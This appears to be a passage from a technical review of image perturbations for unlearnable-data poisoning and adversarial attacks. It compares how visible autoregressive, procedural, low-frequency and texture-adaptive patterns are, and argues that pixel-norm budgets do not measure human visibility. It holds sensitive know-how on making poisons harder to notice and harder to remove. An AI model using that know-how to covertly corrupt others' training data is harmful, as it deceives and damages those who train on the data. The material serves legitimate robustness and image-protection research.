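Whether the cropped version looks better depends on the photograph. The strip runs along the top, where outdoor pictures often have sky, and a band of noise at 7.9 steps across a clear sky would probably make the perturbation noticeable. Observers in Winkler and Süsstrunk's experiment looked for the spots where noise was most visible. If the smoothest part of the picture is a face in the middle, cropping makes the noise on it stronger.

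Some other weights reverse the effect. If the interior has twice the border's RMS size, scaling sets the interior to 4.8 steps and the border to 2.4. Cropping removes the fainter border and lowers the interior to 4.6. On a 96 × 96 picture, the start signal would cover only 4% of the pixels, so both effects would be smaller.

An uncropped perturbation has white noise along two sides and a structured pattern everywhere else, and viewers might also notice the straight line where the two textures meet. Cropping removes that line. But if the pattern's energy lies at medium scales, the earlier experiments suggest that the pattern will be easier to see than white noise of equal strength in the same place.

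### Limiting the largest change instead

Many poisoning methods limit the l-infinity norm, usually to 8/255. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the l2 norm because an AR pattern can contain a few isolated high values that would exceed this limit. They also made a version that stays within the limit by scaling down the whole pattern until its largest value is 8/255.

The largest value then sets the strength of the whole pattern. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, the largest of 3,072 is about 3.7 times the RMS size. Most of the pattern is therefore faint, with an RMS size near 2.2 steps and a PSNR of about 41 decibels. This version changes the picture less than the l2 version does, because its 8 steps are a maximum, while the l2 version's 4.6 steps are an RMS size. It is also a weaker poison, with a clean accuracy of 20.5% instead of 11.8%.

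Clipping only the extreme values would leave the rest of the pattern stronger, but it would break the relation between neighbouring pixels. In the worked example, if clipping lowers the input of 1.4 to 1.0, the weighted sum of the eight inputs drops to 0.186 while the new pixel stays at 0.325, so the filter gives −0.139 instead of zero. Each interior pixel belongs to nine windows, so clipping one changes nine filter responses.

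Replacing every value with +8 or −8, according to its sign, uses the full limit but does even more damage. With the weights in the first table, the weighted sum of eight inputs of equal size has that same size only if all eight have the same sign.

Clamping pixel values at black and white breaks the relation in the same way, but only in very dark or very bright areas. Saving the picture in an ordinary file also rounds each value to a whole step, so the matching filter's response to the pattern is small rather than exactly zero.

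### How well the poison works

In the 2022 experiments, AR poisoning brought a standard classifier, ResNet-18, close to or below the level of guessing:

| Data set | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after AR poisoning | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.4% | 6.8% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 11.8% | 10% |
| STL-10 (96 × 96 photographs) | 83.7% | 11.7% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.3% | 4.2% | 1% |

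The same ten classes of weights were used for the first three data sets, since the method does not depend on the pictures. On CIFAR-10, seven types of network stayed below 20% accuracy. Common ways of varying the training pictures, such as blanking out squares or blending two pictures, did not help.

The perturbations' main weakness at the time was adversarial training, which trains the network on images that an attack keeps altering. With a strong enough attack, this training restored accuracy to 81%, the same as adversarial training on clean data.

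Clean pictures in the training set also limit the damage. In the original experiments, a network trained on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 reached 81.0% accuracy, and adding AR-poisoned pictures for the other nine tenths lowered this to 76.1%. The researchers called the poisoned data "worse than useless". *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, which used different training settings, reported that adding the poisoned pictures instead raised accuracy from about 70% to 79.6%.

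Later defences have been more damaging to the method. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, compared 13 poisoning methods on CIFAR-10. For AR, ResNet-18 reached these accuracies on clean pictures:

| Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7% |
| Orthogonal projection | 29.5% |
| Random matrix transformation | 33.7% |
| Conversion to greyscale | 38.9% |
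| Adversarial augmentation | 45.8% |
| JPEG compression | 81.3% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% |
| Cleaning by a diffusion model | 87.2% |

AR was the third most effective poison without a defence. It ranked sixth on average over all eight conditions, with a mean accuracy of 51.5%. The best method, which Wang and colleagues propose, had a mean accuracy of 23.3%.

Orthogonal projection works poorly against AR because it removes features that a linear model can find. *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) gives the same explanation. Greyscale conversion works somewhat better, perhaps because it takes a weighted sum of three patterns, and no single 3 × 3 filter generally cancels that sum.

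The poison may also fail if the scraper trains a model for something other than classification. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) trained networks on several tasks at once, such as recognising scenes and dividing pictures into regions. AR and the other poisons they tried had little effect on performance.

AR has also lost some of its computational advantage. The 2022 paper presents it as requiring little compute because it needs no trained network. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* measured a generation time of more than four hours for AR perturbations on CIFAR-10, compared with 41 seconds for its own method.

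JPEG compression matters most for visibility because it is so common and saves space mainly by storing fine detail less precisely, which people are least likely to notice. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, even mild compression, at a quality setting of 90, raised accuracy on the AR poison from 17.6% to 53.5%. At a setting of 50, accuracy reached 86.5%, nearly the same as with clean pictures. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, found that several other poisons also largely stopped working once a filter removed the fine detail.

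A poisoner who relies on fine detail to keep a pattern hidden thus puts it where routine compression will destroy it.

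## Procedural, low-frequency and image-adaptive perturbations

Making a perturbation weaker in smooth areas of an image and stronger in busy ones hides it more reliably than making it smooth or texture-like. Autoregressive patterns get their texture from randomly drawn weights, but the structure of other attacks is chosen more deliberately. Some use textures from computer graphics, some keep only coarse detail, and some vary in strength to suit the image. Researchers judged the visibility of most of these attacks by eye or with a formula, without testing it on human participants.

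### Textures from computer graphics

Film studios and game developers use procedural noise, a family of formulas that generate textures such as marble or cloud. Co, de Maupeou and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, used these formulas to make patterns that fool image classifiers on many pictures at once. The best known of them, Perlin noise, works in three steps:

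1. Lay a square grid over the picture, with λ pixels between grid points.
2. Draw an arrow of length one in a random direction at each grid point. The arrow defines a sloping plane that has height zero at the grid point and rises in the arrow's direction.
3. For each pixel, find the heights of the four planes at the corners of its grid cell, and blend them so that nearer corners count more.

The blending weights follow the curve s(t) = 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³, where t runs from 0 to 1 across the cell. The curve is flat at both ends, so the surface has no creases where cells meet. The surface has smooth bumps and dips, each about one cell wide, so its typical wavelength is roughly two cells.

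Co and colleagues add up to four such landscapes, halving the grid spacing each time but keeping the height the same, so each octave has about the same energy, as in a photograph with a 1/f² spectrum. But they also pass the height p through a sine function, sin(2πφp), which turns the hills into light and dark bands, like the contour lines on a map. The bands are narrow on steep slopes and broad on hilltops.

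With a single landscape, the slope at a grid point is exactly 1/λ per pixel, so the bands there have φ/λ cycles per pixel. If λ is 60 and φ is 6, one cycle takes ten pixels, or 3 cycles per degree on the monitor with 30 pixels per degree. This is close to the peak of the eye's sensitivity. The sine function replaces a photograph-like spectrum with one that depends mostly on the attacker's choice of φ.

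*On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2021) tests two types of procedural noise. Simplex noise uses a grid of triangles instead of squares, which avoids the visible horizontal and vertical bias of Perlin noise. Worley noise scatters points at random and shades each pixel by its distance from the nearest point, producing a pattern of cells.

The table shows how often these patterns made the Inception v3 classifier give a wrong label. The limit is the l-infinity budget, in brightness steps out of 255.

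| Pattern | Limit | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Random, each value +16 or −16 | 16 | 27% |
| Gabor noise* | 16 | 49% |
| Perlin noise with sine bands | 16 | 58% |
| Simplex noise | 12 | 49% |
| Worley noise, 100 points | 12 | 63% |

*Small striped patches, scattered at random. The figures for random, Gabor and Perlin noise are medians over many patterns.

Structure helps to fool the classifier, but neither group measured how it affects the perturbation's appearance. Co and colleagues use the l-infinity limit as a stand-in for human perception, and acknowledge that coarse patterns look more visible than fine ones of the same norm. Yan and colleagues also tested limits of 4 and 8 steps, but reported only error rates.

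The budgets are large. A sine pattern whose peaks just reach 16 steps has an RMS size of 16/√2 = 11.3 steps, which gives a PSNR of 27 decibels and six times the energy of the autoregressive poisons. The patterns are also coarse. In a picture 299 pixels wide, 100 Worley points are about 30 pixels apart, so the cells repeat about once per degree. Noise that coarse is easier to see than white noise according to castleCSF, but slightly harder to see according to Ahumada and Watson's curve.

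Perlin noise looks natural in a film because an artist puts it where it fits, such as a marble texture on a marble column. An attacker applies it to the whole picture regardless of its content, so even a realistic texture can look out of place. In an example from Co and colleagues, Perlin noise covers a tabby cat, and the classifier labels the image "shower curtain". Another label that Perlin noise often produced is "brain coral".

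Attackers may also have reason to choose the more visible versions. Gabor noise with broader stripes fooled all five classifiers more often, and stripe width correlated most strongly with the fooling rate (0.90) for the only adversarially trained classifier. With Perlin noise, finer bands worked better against the other four.

### Keeping only coarse detail

Smoother noise is not always harder to see. The clearest counterexample comes from *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019). They used the discrete cosine transform, which writes a picture as a sum of cosine waves. For pictures of 299 × 299 pixels, they kept the n × n lowest-frequency waves of the perturbation and set the rest to zero. They applied this restriction throughout the attack, so it searched for the most effective pattern among the remaining waves. With n = 128, 128²/299² = 18.3%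 of the waves remain.

Sharma and colleagues judged perturbations with n of 128 or less to be perceptible at an l-infinity budget of 16/255, and unrestricted perturbations with the same budget to be imperceptible. They based both judgements on example pictures and did not test observers.

The claim about unrestricted perturbations is doubtful. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw altered photographs of faces beside the originals and picked out the altered one 88.3% of the time at 16/255. The study tested a different attack, but it shows that a limit of 16/255 doesn't guarantee invisibility. The example pictures are better evidence that coarse perturbations are easier to see than unrestricted ones.

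The formula for visible energy predicts the same thing. Wave number k of the cosine transform has k/2 cycles across the picture, so n = 128 allows up to 63.5 cycles in 299 pixels, or 6.4 cycles per degree at 30 pixels per degree. The next table compares the perturbation's visible energy with that of white noise of the same total energy on a plain background, assuming that the perturbation's energy is spread evenly over the remaining waves.

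| n | Finest horizontal wave, cycles per degree | Ahumada and Watson | castleCSF, 100 square degrees* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 (white noise) | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 256 | 12.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 128 | 6.4 | 3 | 4 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 7 |
| 32 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 5 |

*Approximate, interpolated from the sensitivities given earlier.

Removing fine detail at first makes a perturbation more visible, because it concentrates the energy at the frequencies where the eye is most sensitive. Visibility falls only when almost only broad blotches are left. Real attacks do not spread their energy evenly, and an l-infinity limit does not fix their total energy, so the table is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

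Sharma and colleagues restricted the frequencies to make attacks more effective, not to hide them. Against classifiers with adversarial training and other defences, low-frequency perturbations worked much better than unrestricted ones in most of their tests. Masks that kept an equal number of medium, high or random frequencies did worse, so the benefit came from the low frequencies and not simply from a smaller search. Against undefended classifiers, the restriction gave no advantage. On CIFAR-10's small pictures, the restriction weakened the attack. Its success rate against a defended network fell from 54.6% with all 32 × 32 waves to 26.5% with 4 × 4.

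### Following the texture of the picture

An attacker can also vary the pattern's strength across the image without changing its frequencies. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, illustrate this by changing ten pixels in a photograph by the same amount. The changes are hard to find on an untidy desk but noticeable on a black bag on the floor.

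Their attack measures the perturbation with a weighted distance. For each pixel, it takes the standard deviation (SD) of the 3 × 3 square around it, and then adds up

D = Σ |δᵢ| / SD(xᵢ)

A change therefore counts ten times as much where the SD is 2 steps as where it is 20. The attack repeatedly alters the pixels that shift the classifier's output most per unit increase in D.

Suppose half of a picture is sky with an SD of 2 steps, and the other half is gravel with an SD of 20. An owner wants to add white noise with an RMS size of 4.6 steps over the whole picture. Winkler and Süsstrunk found that the threshold for white noise rises about 5.5 times when the activity of the background rises tenfold, so we can compare three ways of spending this budget:

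| Strength of the noise | In the sky | In the gravel | Visibility of the worse half* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 4.6 steps | 4.6 steps | 1 |
| Proportional to SD | 0.65 steps | 6.5 steps | 0.26 |
| Proportional to the threshold | 1.2 steps | 6.4 steps | 0.25 |

*Noise strength divided by the local threshold, relative to uniform noise.

All three versions have the same l2 norm and a PSNR of 34.9 decibels. Weighting by SD overcorrects, because it makes the noise ten times as strong in the gravel as in the sky, while the gravel can hide noise only 5.5 times as strong. This has almost no effect on overall visibility, since most of the energy has to go into the gravel anyway. With either weighting, the owner could make the whole perturbation nearly four times as strong before it became as visible as the uniform version.

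Part of this gain disappears under an l-infinity limit. If the uniform noise is already at the limit, the owner can weaken it in the sky but can't strengthen it in the gravel, so the perturbation has less energy and may be less effective.

In a perfectly plain area, the SD in the 3 × 3 window is zero and the distance is undefined, so a program needs to set a small minimum SD. The method also counts a sharp edge between two plain areas as texture, although edges hide noise poorly. Luo and colleagues support their method with example pictures and with their own distance, which averaged 52 on CIFAR-10 for their attack and 92 for a rival attack. Their attack is designed to keep that distance small, so the comparison doesn't show that people notice its perturbations less.

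Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, deal with some of the edges. They calculate one SD from a pixel and its left and right neighbours, σₓ, and another from the pixel and the neighbours above and below, σᵧ. The permitted change depends on the smaller of the two:

σ = √min(σₓ, σᵧ), and x′ = (1 + λσ)·x, with λ between −κ and κ

Along a vertical edge, brightness doesn't change from one row to the next, so σᵧ is zero and the pixel must stay as it is. Pixels on horizontal edges and in plain areas must also stay unchanged, but those on diagonal edges can change because brightness varies in both directions. The rule uses one λ for all three colour channels, so it mostly changes brightness rather than colour. The change is proportional to x, so it is smaller in dark areas, where the eye is more sensitive to pixel changes.

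The square root makes the rule fairly lenient in almost plain areas. With κ = 0.4, the researchers' setting for CIFAR-10, a mid-grey pixel may change by 4.5 steps where σₓ and σᵧ are both 2 steps, and by 14 where both are 20.

Croce and Hein's attack concentrates its changes on a small share of the pixels. In one pair of examples, two attacks each change 2.7% of the pixels. The attack with a single limit for the whole picture leaves clearly visible specks, while Croce and Hein call the one that follows local variation "imperceivable". The comparison doesn't control for the size of the changes, and readers have to judge the pictures for themselves.

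### Maps of just-noticeable differences

A just-noticeable-difference (JND) map estimates how much each pixel can change before people notice. Such maps are now common in watermarking, which hides an identifying signal in a picture. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a typical map that accounts for local brightness and for contrast masking, estimated from how steeply brightness changes around each pixel. The map also permits larger changes in blue than in red or green.

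Qiu, Fang and Chang (2026), in *CASIAL*, multiply the watermark by such a map J:

x′ = x + J(x)·(w − x)

Here w is the watermarked image before the correction. In *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026), the map's strength multiplier typically ranges from 0.0001 to 0.128, so the most sensitive areas receive almost no signal.

Qiu and colleagues compared versions of their watermark with and without the map at nearly the same PSNR (40.8 decibels). The map improved both perceptual metrics they used. SSIM, which compares local structure and equals 1 for identical pictures, rose from 0.967 to 0.978. LPIPS, which compares a neural network's responses to the pictures and equals 0 for identical ones, fell from 0.020 to 0.007. This is good evidence that the signal's arrangement mattered apart from its size. It is weaker evidence about the effect of placement alone, because the network that creates the watermark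 may also learn a different pattern when trained with the map.

*Mask Image Watermarking* (2025) reports a similar comparison by eye. A watermark trained only to keep the pixel error small had high PSNR and SSIM but often left visible artefacts. Using a JND map reduced these artefacts considerably, while PSNR and SSIM stayed about the same.

Perturbations that stop image generators from imitating an artist's style are harder to hide than watermarks, because they have to be stronger and cover the whole work. In *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models*, Ahn, Ahn and colleagues (2024) found that protecting only the central or facial area left enough clean material for a generator to copy. They therefore perturbed the whole picture and varied the strength using maps, comparing five kinds based on brightness, contrast masking, the contrast sensitivity function,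 local standard deviation and entropy (a measure of complexity).

All five improved picture quality by a similar amount, but so did a map of random values:

| Map | Difference from the original (DISTS, lower is better) | Protection (FID, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.212 | 299 |
| Single JND maps | 0.169–0.175 | 273–285 |
| Combined JND map | 0.171 | 287 |
| Random values | 0.170 | 278 |

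DISTS is another perceptual metric, and FID here measures how far the generator's imitations are from the artist's work. The method penalises the perturbation wherever the map is above zero, so any map, even a random one, makes the perturbation weaker overall. That probably accounts for most of the improvement in DISTS. Alternatively, DISTS may be only weakly sensitive to where a perturbation lies. At the same DISTS score, the combined JND map preserved more protection than the random one.

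Ahn and colleagues also showed 60 people an original artwork with two protected versions and asked which version looked better. They report that the votes favoured their method. But besides using the map, the full method predicts how much protection each area needs and penalises visible changes in several other ways, so it's unclear from the votes how much the map contributed.

Some protection tools produce patterns that follow the picture's content even without an explicit visibility map. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) examined Glaze and Nightshade, two tools that artists use against image generators. Both tools' perturbations depended on the picture's local content and did not behave like independent noise. This may or may not make them harder to see.

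### How much comes from correlation and how much from placement

Strength maps can hide noise without making it correlated. If nᵢ and nⱼ are the values of white noise at two pixels, and mᵢ and mⱼ are the map's values there, the average product of the weighted noise is

mᵢ·mⱼ · average(nᵢ·nⱼ) = 0

The weighted noise varies in strength across the image, but its values are still uncorrelated and its average power spectrum is still flat. The fourfold gain in the sky-and-gravel example therefore comes entirely from where the noise is stronger or weaker.

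Correlation has a smaller effect at ordinary viewing distances, and it can make noise either more or less visible. Noise at 10–20 cycles per degree has about a third of the visible energy of white noise, so on a plain background its RMS size can be about 1.7 times as large for the same visibility. Low-frequency noise with n = 128 has three to four times the visible energy of white noise, so its RMS size would have to be 1.7 to 2 times smaller. Correlation makes the coarse patterns that work best against defended classifiers easier to see.

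Using a map to place the perturbation only helps when the picture has both plain and busy areas. In a photograph of only clear sky or only gravel, no area hides the perturbation better than another. In a mixed picture, the advantage of placement should depend less on viewing distance than the advantage of fine noise does, because enlarging the picture leaves a plain sky plain but makes fine noise coarser and easier to see.

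These figures come from models and from thresholds measured separately. None of the studies above ran a direct test, which would show people white and correlated noise of equal energy, each with and without a strength map, on the same pictures.

An owner could combine the two approaches by multiplying an autoregressive pattern by a strength map, but this can damage the poison. If the map changes within a 3 × 3 window, it scales neighbouring values by different amounts, and the pattern's matching filter no longer gives zero. A map that varies slowly would keep the output close to zero. Luo and colleagues' standard deviation can jump from one pixel to the next, so an owner would have to smooth it first.

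## What pixel norms limit and what they miss

A norm budget limits how far a perturbation can move a picture's pixel values, but not how visible it is. Norms don't measure how the changes are arranged or how they relate to the picture they are added to. People therefore notice some perturbations well within the usual budgets and overlook others that far exceed them. Budgets are still useful for comparing attacks and for proving that a classifier can withstand them.

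### What a budget guarantees

The common norms belong to one family. For any p of 1 or more, the lp norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 2, this is the l2 norm. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum and the result approaches the l-infinity norm. Researchers also use an "l0 norm", which counts the changed values.

An l-infinity budget of 8/255 keeps every value in the altered picture within 8 brightness steps of the original. Anyone with both files can check this without knowing the screen, the viewing distance or the viewer. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls norms "convenient to implement and to study mathematically".

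Pixel norms are convenient to implement because an attack can easily stay within the budget as it searches for a perturbation δ. After each small change to δ, the attack clips every value to between −ε and ε for an l-infinity budget. For an l2 budget, it multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ if the norm exceeds ε.

Norms also make proofs of robustness possible. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. A perturbation that adds δᵢ to each pixel changes the total by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. If no δᵢ exceeds ε in absolute value, this change is at most ε·(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) in either direction. When a picture's total is further from zero than that, no perturbation within the ε limit can change the answer. Proofs for deep networks are harder but often use bounds of the same kind.

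Pixel norms give no such guarantee about visibility, even for very small budgets. On plain mid-grey, broad stripes one step in 255 lighter and darker than the background have a contrast of about 1.7%. That is about seven times the lowest threshold in castleCSF for a large patch, 0.24%, so the stripes should be visible. Carlini and Wagner considered a one-step change impossible to see, which is plausible for fine, irregular changes to a photograph. An ordinary image file can't store a change smaller than one step, so no usable l-infinity budget rules out every visible pattern.

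### Converting between budgets

An l-infinity limit sets a minimum PSNR and a maximum l2 norm. A perturbation reaches these bounds only if it changes every value by the full amount allowed.

| l-infinity limit | Lowest PSNR | Largest l2 norm, 32 × 32 colour picture | Largest l2 norm, 299 × 299 colour picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 36.1 dB | 0.87 | 8.1 |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 1.74 | 16.2 |
| 16/255 | 24.0 dB | 3.48 | 32.5 |

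If the values are instead spread evenly between −ε and ε, the RMS size is ε/√3 and the PSNR is 4.8 decibels higher, or 34.8 decibels for a limit of 8/255. The autoregressive version with this limit has a PSNR of about 41 decibels. Two perturbations with the same l-infinity budget can therefore differ more than tenfold in energy.

An l2 budget ε limits a perturbation's total energy, so the same budget allows a smaller mean squared change in a larger image. A perturbation that uses the whole budget has PSNR = 10 log₁₀(n/ε²), where n is the number of values in the image.

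| Colour picture | RMS size at ε = 1 | PSNR at ε = 1 | ε needed for 4.6 steps RMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 4.6 steps | 34.9 dB | 1 |
| 96 × 96 | 1.5 steps | 44.4 dB | 3 |
| 224 × 224 | 0.7 steps | 51.8 dB | 7 |

An l2 budget of 1 allows noticeable grain in a thumbnail, but in a picture of 224 × 224 pixels it allows an average change of less than one brightness step per value. Raising the budget in proportion to the square root of the number of values keeps the RMS size constant, but it also lets an attacker make larger changes in one place. With a budget of 7, the attacker could change every value in one 32 × 32 patch of the larger picture by 32 steps and leave the rest alone.

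Papers sometimes mix the two kinds of limit. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* keeps the limits from each method's original paper, so it tests autoregressive perturbations with an l2 norm of 1 alongside methods with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the l-infinity limit allows up to three times as much energy as the l2 limit.

### Sorting white noise into a ramp

Suppose we fill a grey pattern of 256 × 256 pixels with white noise of 4.6 steps RMS, then sort the pixel values from lowest to highest and write them back row by row from the top. The static becomes a smooth ramp, dark at the top and light at the bottom. As with the shuffled cloud described earlier, the lp norms and the PSNR do not change.

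Over the middle 80% of its height, the ramp rises from about −5.9 to +5.9 steps, or one step every 17 rows. Added to a photograph of a clear sky, the ramp would look like slightly uneven light, if anyone noticed it, while the original static would look like grain. The same values could also be arranged to spell a word, with the highest inside the letters and the rest outside.

Choosing a different p can't solve this, because every lp norm treats all positions alike. The norm also doesn't depend on the clean picture x, so a perturbation has the same norm over gravel as over sky.

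The choice of p can still indirectly affect how the pixel changes are arranged, because an attack may find a different pattern under a different limit. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) compared attacks with p between 1 and 2. Values from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best compromise between concentrating the change in a few pixels and producing a smooth pattern. They measured smoothness with formulas rather than observers, and smoother noise can be easier to see.

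### Large norms that people hardly notice

Moving a photograph one pixel to the right gives each pixel its neighbour's old value. If the picture's values have a standard deviation σ and neighbouring values have a correlation ρ, the RMS change is

σ·√(2(1 − ρ))

With σ = 60 steps and ρ = 0.95, the RMS change is 19 steps, about four times that of the autoregressive poisons, yet few people would notice that the photograph had moved.

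*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives two examples from earlier work, 32 × 32 pixel pictures of a dog and a horse. A slight shift or rotation changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each picture and produced an l2 norm of at least 15.83. That is an RMS change of about 73 steps and a PSNR of 10.9 decibels, yet the pictures still look much the same to a person. A classifier mistook the altered dog for a cat and the altered horse for a truck.

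This gap also affects defences. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that classifiers trained to resist l-infinity perturbations remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) describes the opposite case, where removing a few important edges has a small norm but changes what people see.

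### Small norms that change what people see

Goodfellow gives an example from MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel grey images of handwritten digits. In it, a 7 and a 9 differ in only 91 pixels, with an l2 distance of 3.21. White noise of 30 steps RMS over the whole image would have a slightly larger norm, but the 7 would still be easy to read.

Sharif and colleagues tested this kind of failure in three online studies with 399 participants. (The published abstract gives 299, but the groups add up to 399.) Each person labelled 25 small pictures by choosing from ten categories. One group saw untouched pictures, a second saw attacks designed to preserve the pictures' appearance, and a third saw changes designed to mislead people as well as the classifier.

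For the l0 study, a researcher edited the third group's digits by hand, changing about as few pixels as the automatic attack did. For the other two norms, the researchers used photographs from CIFAR-10 and steered the attack towards high similarity to the original, measured by SSIM, for the second group and low similarity for the third. The table gives the average share of correct labels.

| Norm | Size of the change | Untouched | Designed to preserve appearance | Designed to mislead people |
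|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l-infinity | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The l2 study is the clearest evidence that arrangement matters, because both kinds of altered picture were exactly the same l2 distance from the original. In the l-infinity study, the two kinds may also have differed in total energy.

These budgets are much larger than those of today's poisons. On a 32 × 32 colour picture, an l2 norm of 6 is an RMS change of 28 steps and a PSNR of 19.3 decibels. That is stronger than the strongest level in the TID2013 database. The l-infinity limit of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to mislead people at lower limits.

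Their test also sets a low standard for similarity, since people can name an object correctly even when they see that the picture is full of noise. Sharif and colleagues conclude from the 89% score that 6 is a reasonable bound for l2 attacks. That bound may be reasonable for preserving the label, but at 19.3 decibels a viewer who could compare the image with the original would almost certainly notice the change.

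### Finding the just-noticeable change

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured detection instead. They first surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks, of which 27, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms. A fifth of those 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

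The experiment used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation one step at a time and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different from the original, which they could go back to at any time. On four extra trials, obvious noise appeared at step 20. Only the 42 of 68 participants who stopped within two steps of it on all four were kept.

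Two of the ten perturbations came from standard attacks. The other eight changed a chosen set of values by the same number of steps, a, making dark values lighter and light values darker. If such a pattern changes s values, its norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = a·s^(1/p)

Two patterns with the same s therefore have the same lp norm at the same strength, for every p. If people notice one at a lower strength than the other, no lp norm can correctly measure visibility.

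| Picture | Changed values | Number of values | Median strength when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red, at scattered pixels | 288 | 62 steps |
| Cat | Red, around the eyes | 288 | 37 steps |
| Panda | Red, at scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 steps |
| Panda | Red, green and blue, at scattered pixels | 288 | 31 steps |
| Panda | All colours, in a central square | 30,603 | 6 steps |
| Panda | All colours, in the whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 steps |

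People noticed changes around the cat's eyes sooner than scattered ones, and changes in all three colours sooner than changes in red alone. Both results rule out every lp norm as an exact measure of visibility.

The two larger changes to the panda are closer to a real perturbation. The typical participant noticed the square at 6 steps, which is within a budget of 8/255 and gives a PSNR of 42.0 decibels. The typical participant noticed the change to the whole picture at a PSNR of 28.6 decibels, when it had 22 times as much energy as the square. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's border stood out against the panda's black and white fur.

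In the macaw picture, the typical participant noticed a standard attack's pattern at about 2 steps RMS, but noticed a simple change to the whole picture only at 8.5. A PSNR of 42 decibels, which corresponds to about 2 steps RMS, was therefore not enough to hide the attack from people who were looking for a difference.

Sen and colleagues then tested which measure came closest to human judgement. A perfect measure would give the same distance for every just-noticeable change to the same picture. They compared lp norms with SSIM, a neural network's internal responses, and earth mover's distance, which measures how far one picture's pixel values must move to match the other's distribution. The 3-norm gave the most consistent distances, but they still varied widely.

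A moderate p probably works best because people are sensitive to both the strength and the extent of a change. The 1-norm gives too much weight to extent. On the panda, the median 1-norm at which people noticed a standard attack was about 120 times that for scattered coloured dots. The l-infinity norm does not depend on extent, yet people noticed a large square on the cat at 12 steps and a small rectangle only at 35. The 3-norm balances strength and extent better, but it is still the same whether a given set of pixel changes falls on the cat's eyes or is scattered across the image.

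The experiment used only three photographs, and participants decided for themselves what counted as "just noticeable". These limitations affect the exact thresholds more than the conclusion about norms, because the same people judged patterns with equal norms.

### Evidence in recent papers on unlearnable data

Papers on unlearnable data still often treat a norm budget as evidence that a perturbation is invisible. In three papers from 2026 and one from 2024, the evidence ranges from the budget alone to sample pictures and quality metrics.

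Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, use the limit "to ensure visual stealthiness". *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* describes 8/255 as "commonly considered imperceptible", citing a 2021 paper, but also reports PSNR. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, take the same limit from earlier work and show CIFAR-10 examples that they call "generally invisible to humans". Their ethics statement says the experiments involved no human subjects.

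Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024) provide more evidence in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, where they compare their poison with CUDA, an earlier method that blurs all pictures in a class with the same random filter. They show sample pictures and report five quality metrics, all of which favour their method. These results are evidence that it damages pictures less than CUDA does, but they don't establish that people can't see the damage. Neither this paper nor *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports a test with observers in its main text.

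Surveys reflect the same priorities. In their 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues compare unlearnable-data methods by how well they transfer to other models, how they adapt, how ready they are for use and which models they target, but they include no heading for visibility.

Relying on the budget is risky because newer methods rearrange the perturbation while keeping the same kind of limit. Wang and colleagues found that existing poisons contain relatively more medium and fine detail than natural pictures. A scraper can weaken them by starting from a pretrained network and freezing its first layers, which respond mainly to coarser structure. This raised accuracy on the autoregressive poison from 13.9% to 79.3%. Wang and colleagues therefore train their perturbations to match the texture statistics of natural pictures as those first layers represent them. This could make the perturbations easier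 or harder to see, and the norm would not show which.

The poison from Li and colleagues kept a pretrained network's accuracy near 20% even after JPEG compression at a quality setting of 30. Such compression removes much of the fine detail, so the poison probably has considerable energy at coarser scales. If so, it may be easier to see at ordinary viewing distances than white noise of the same norm.

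### A budget as a threat model

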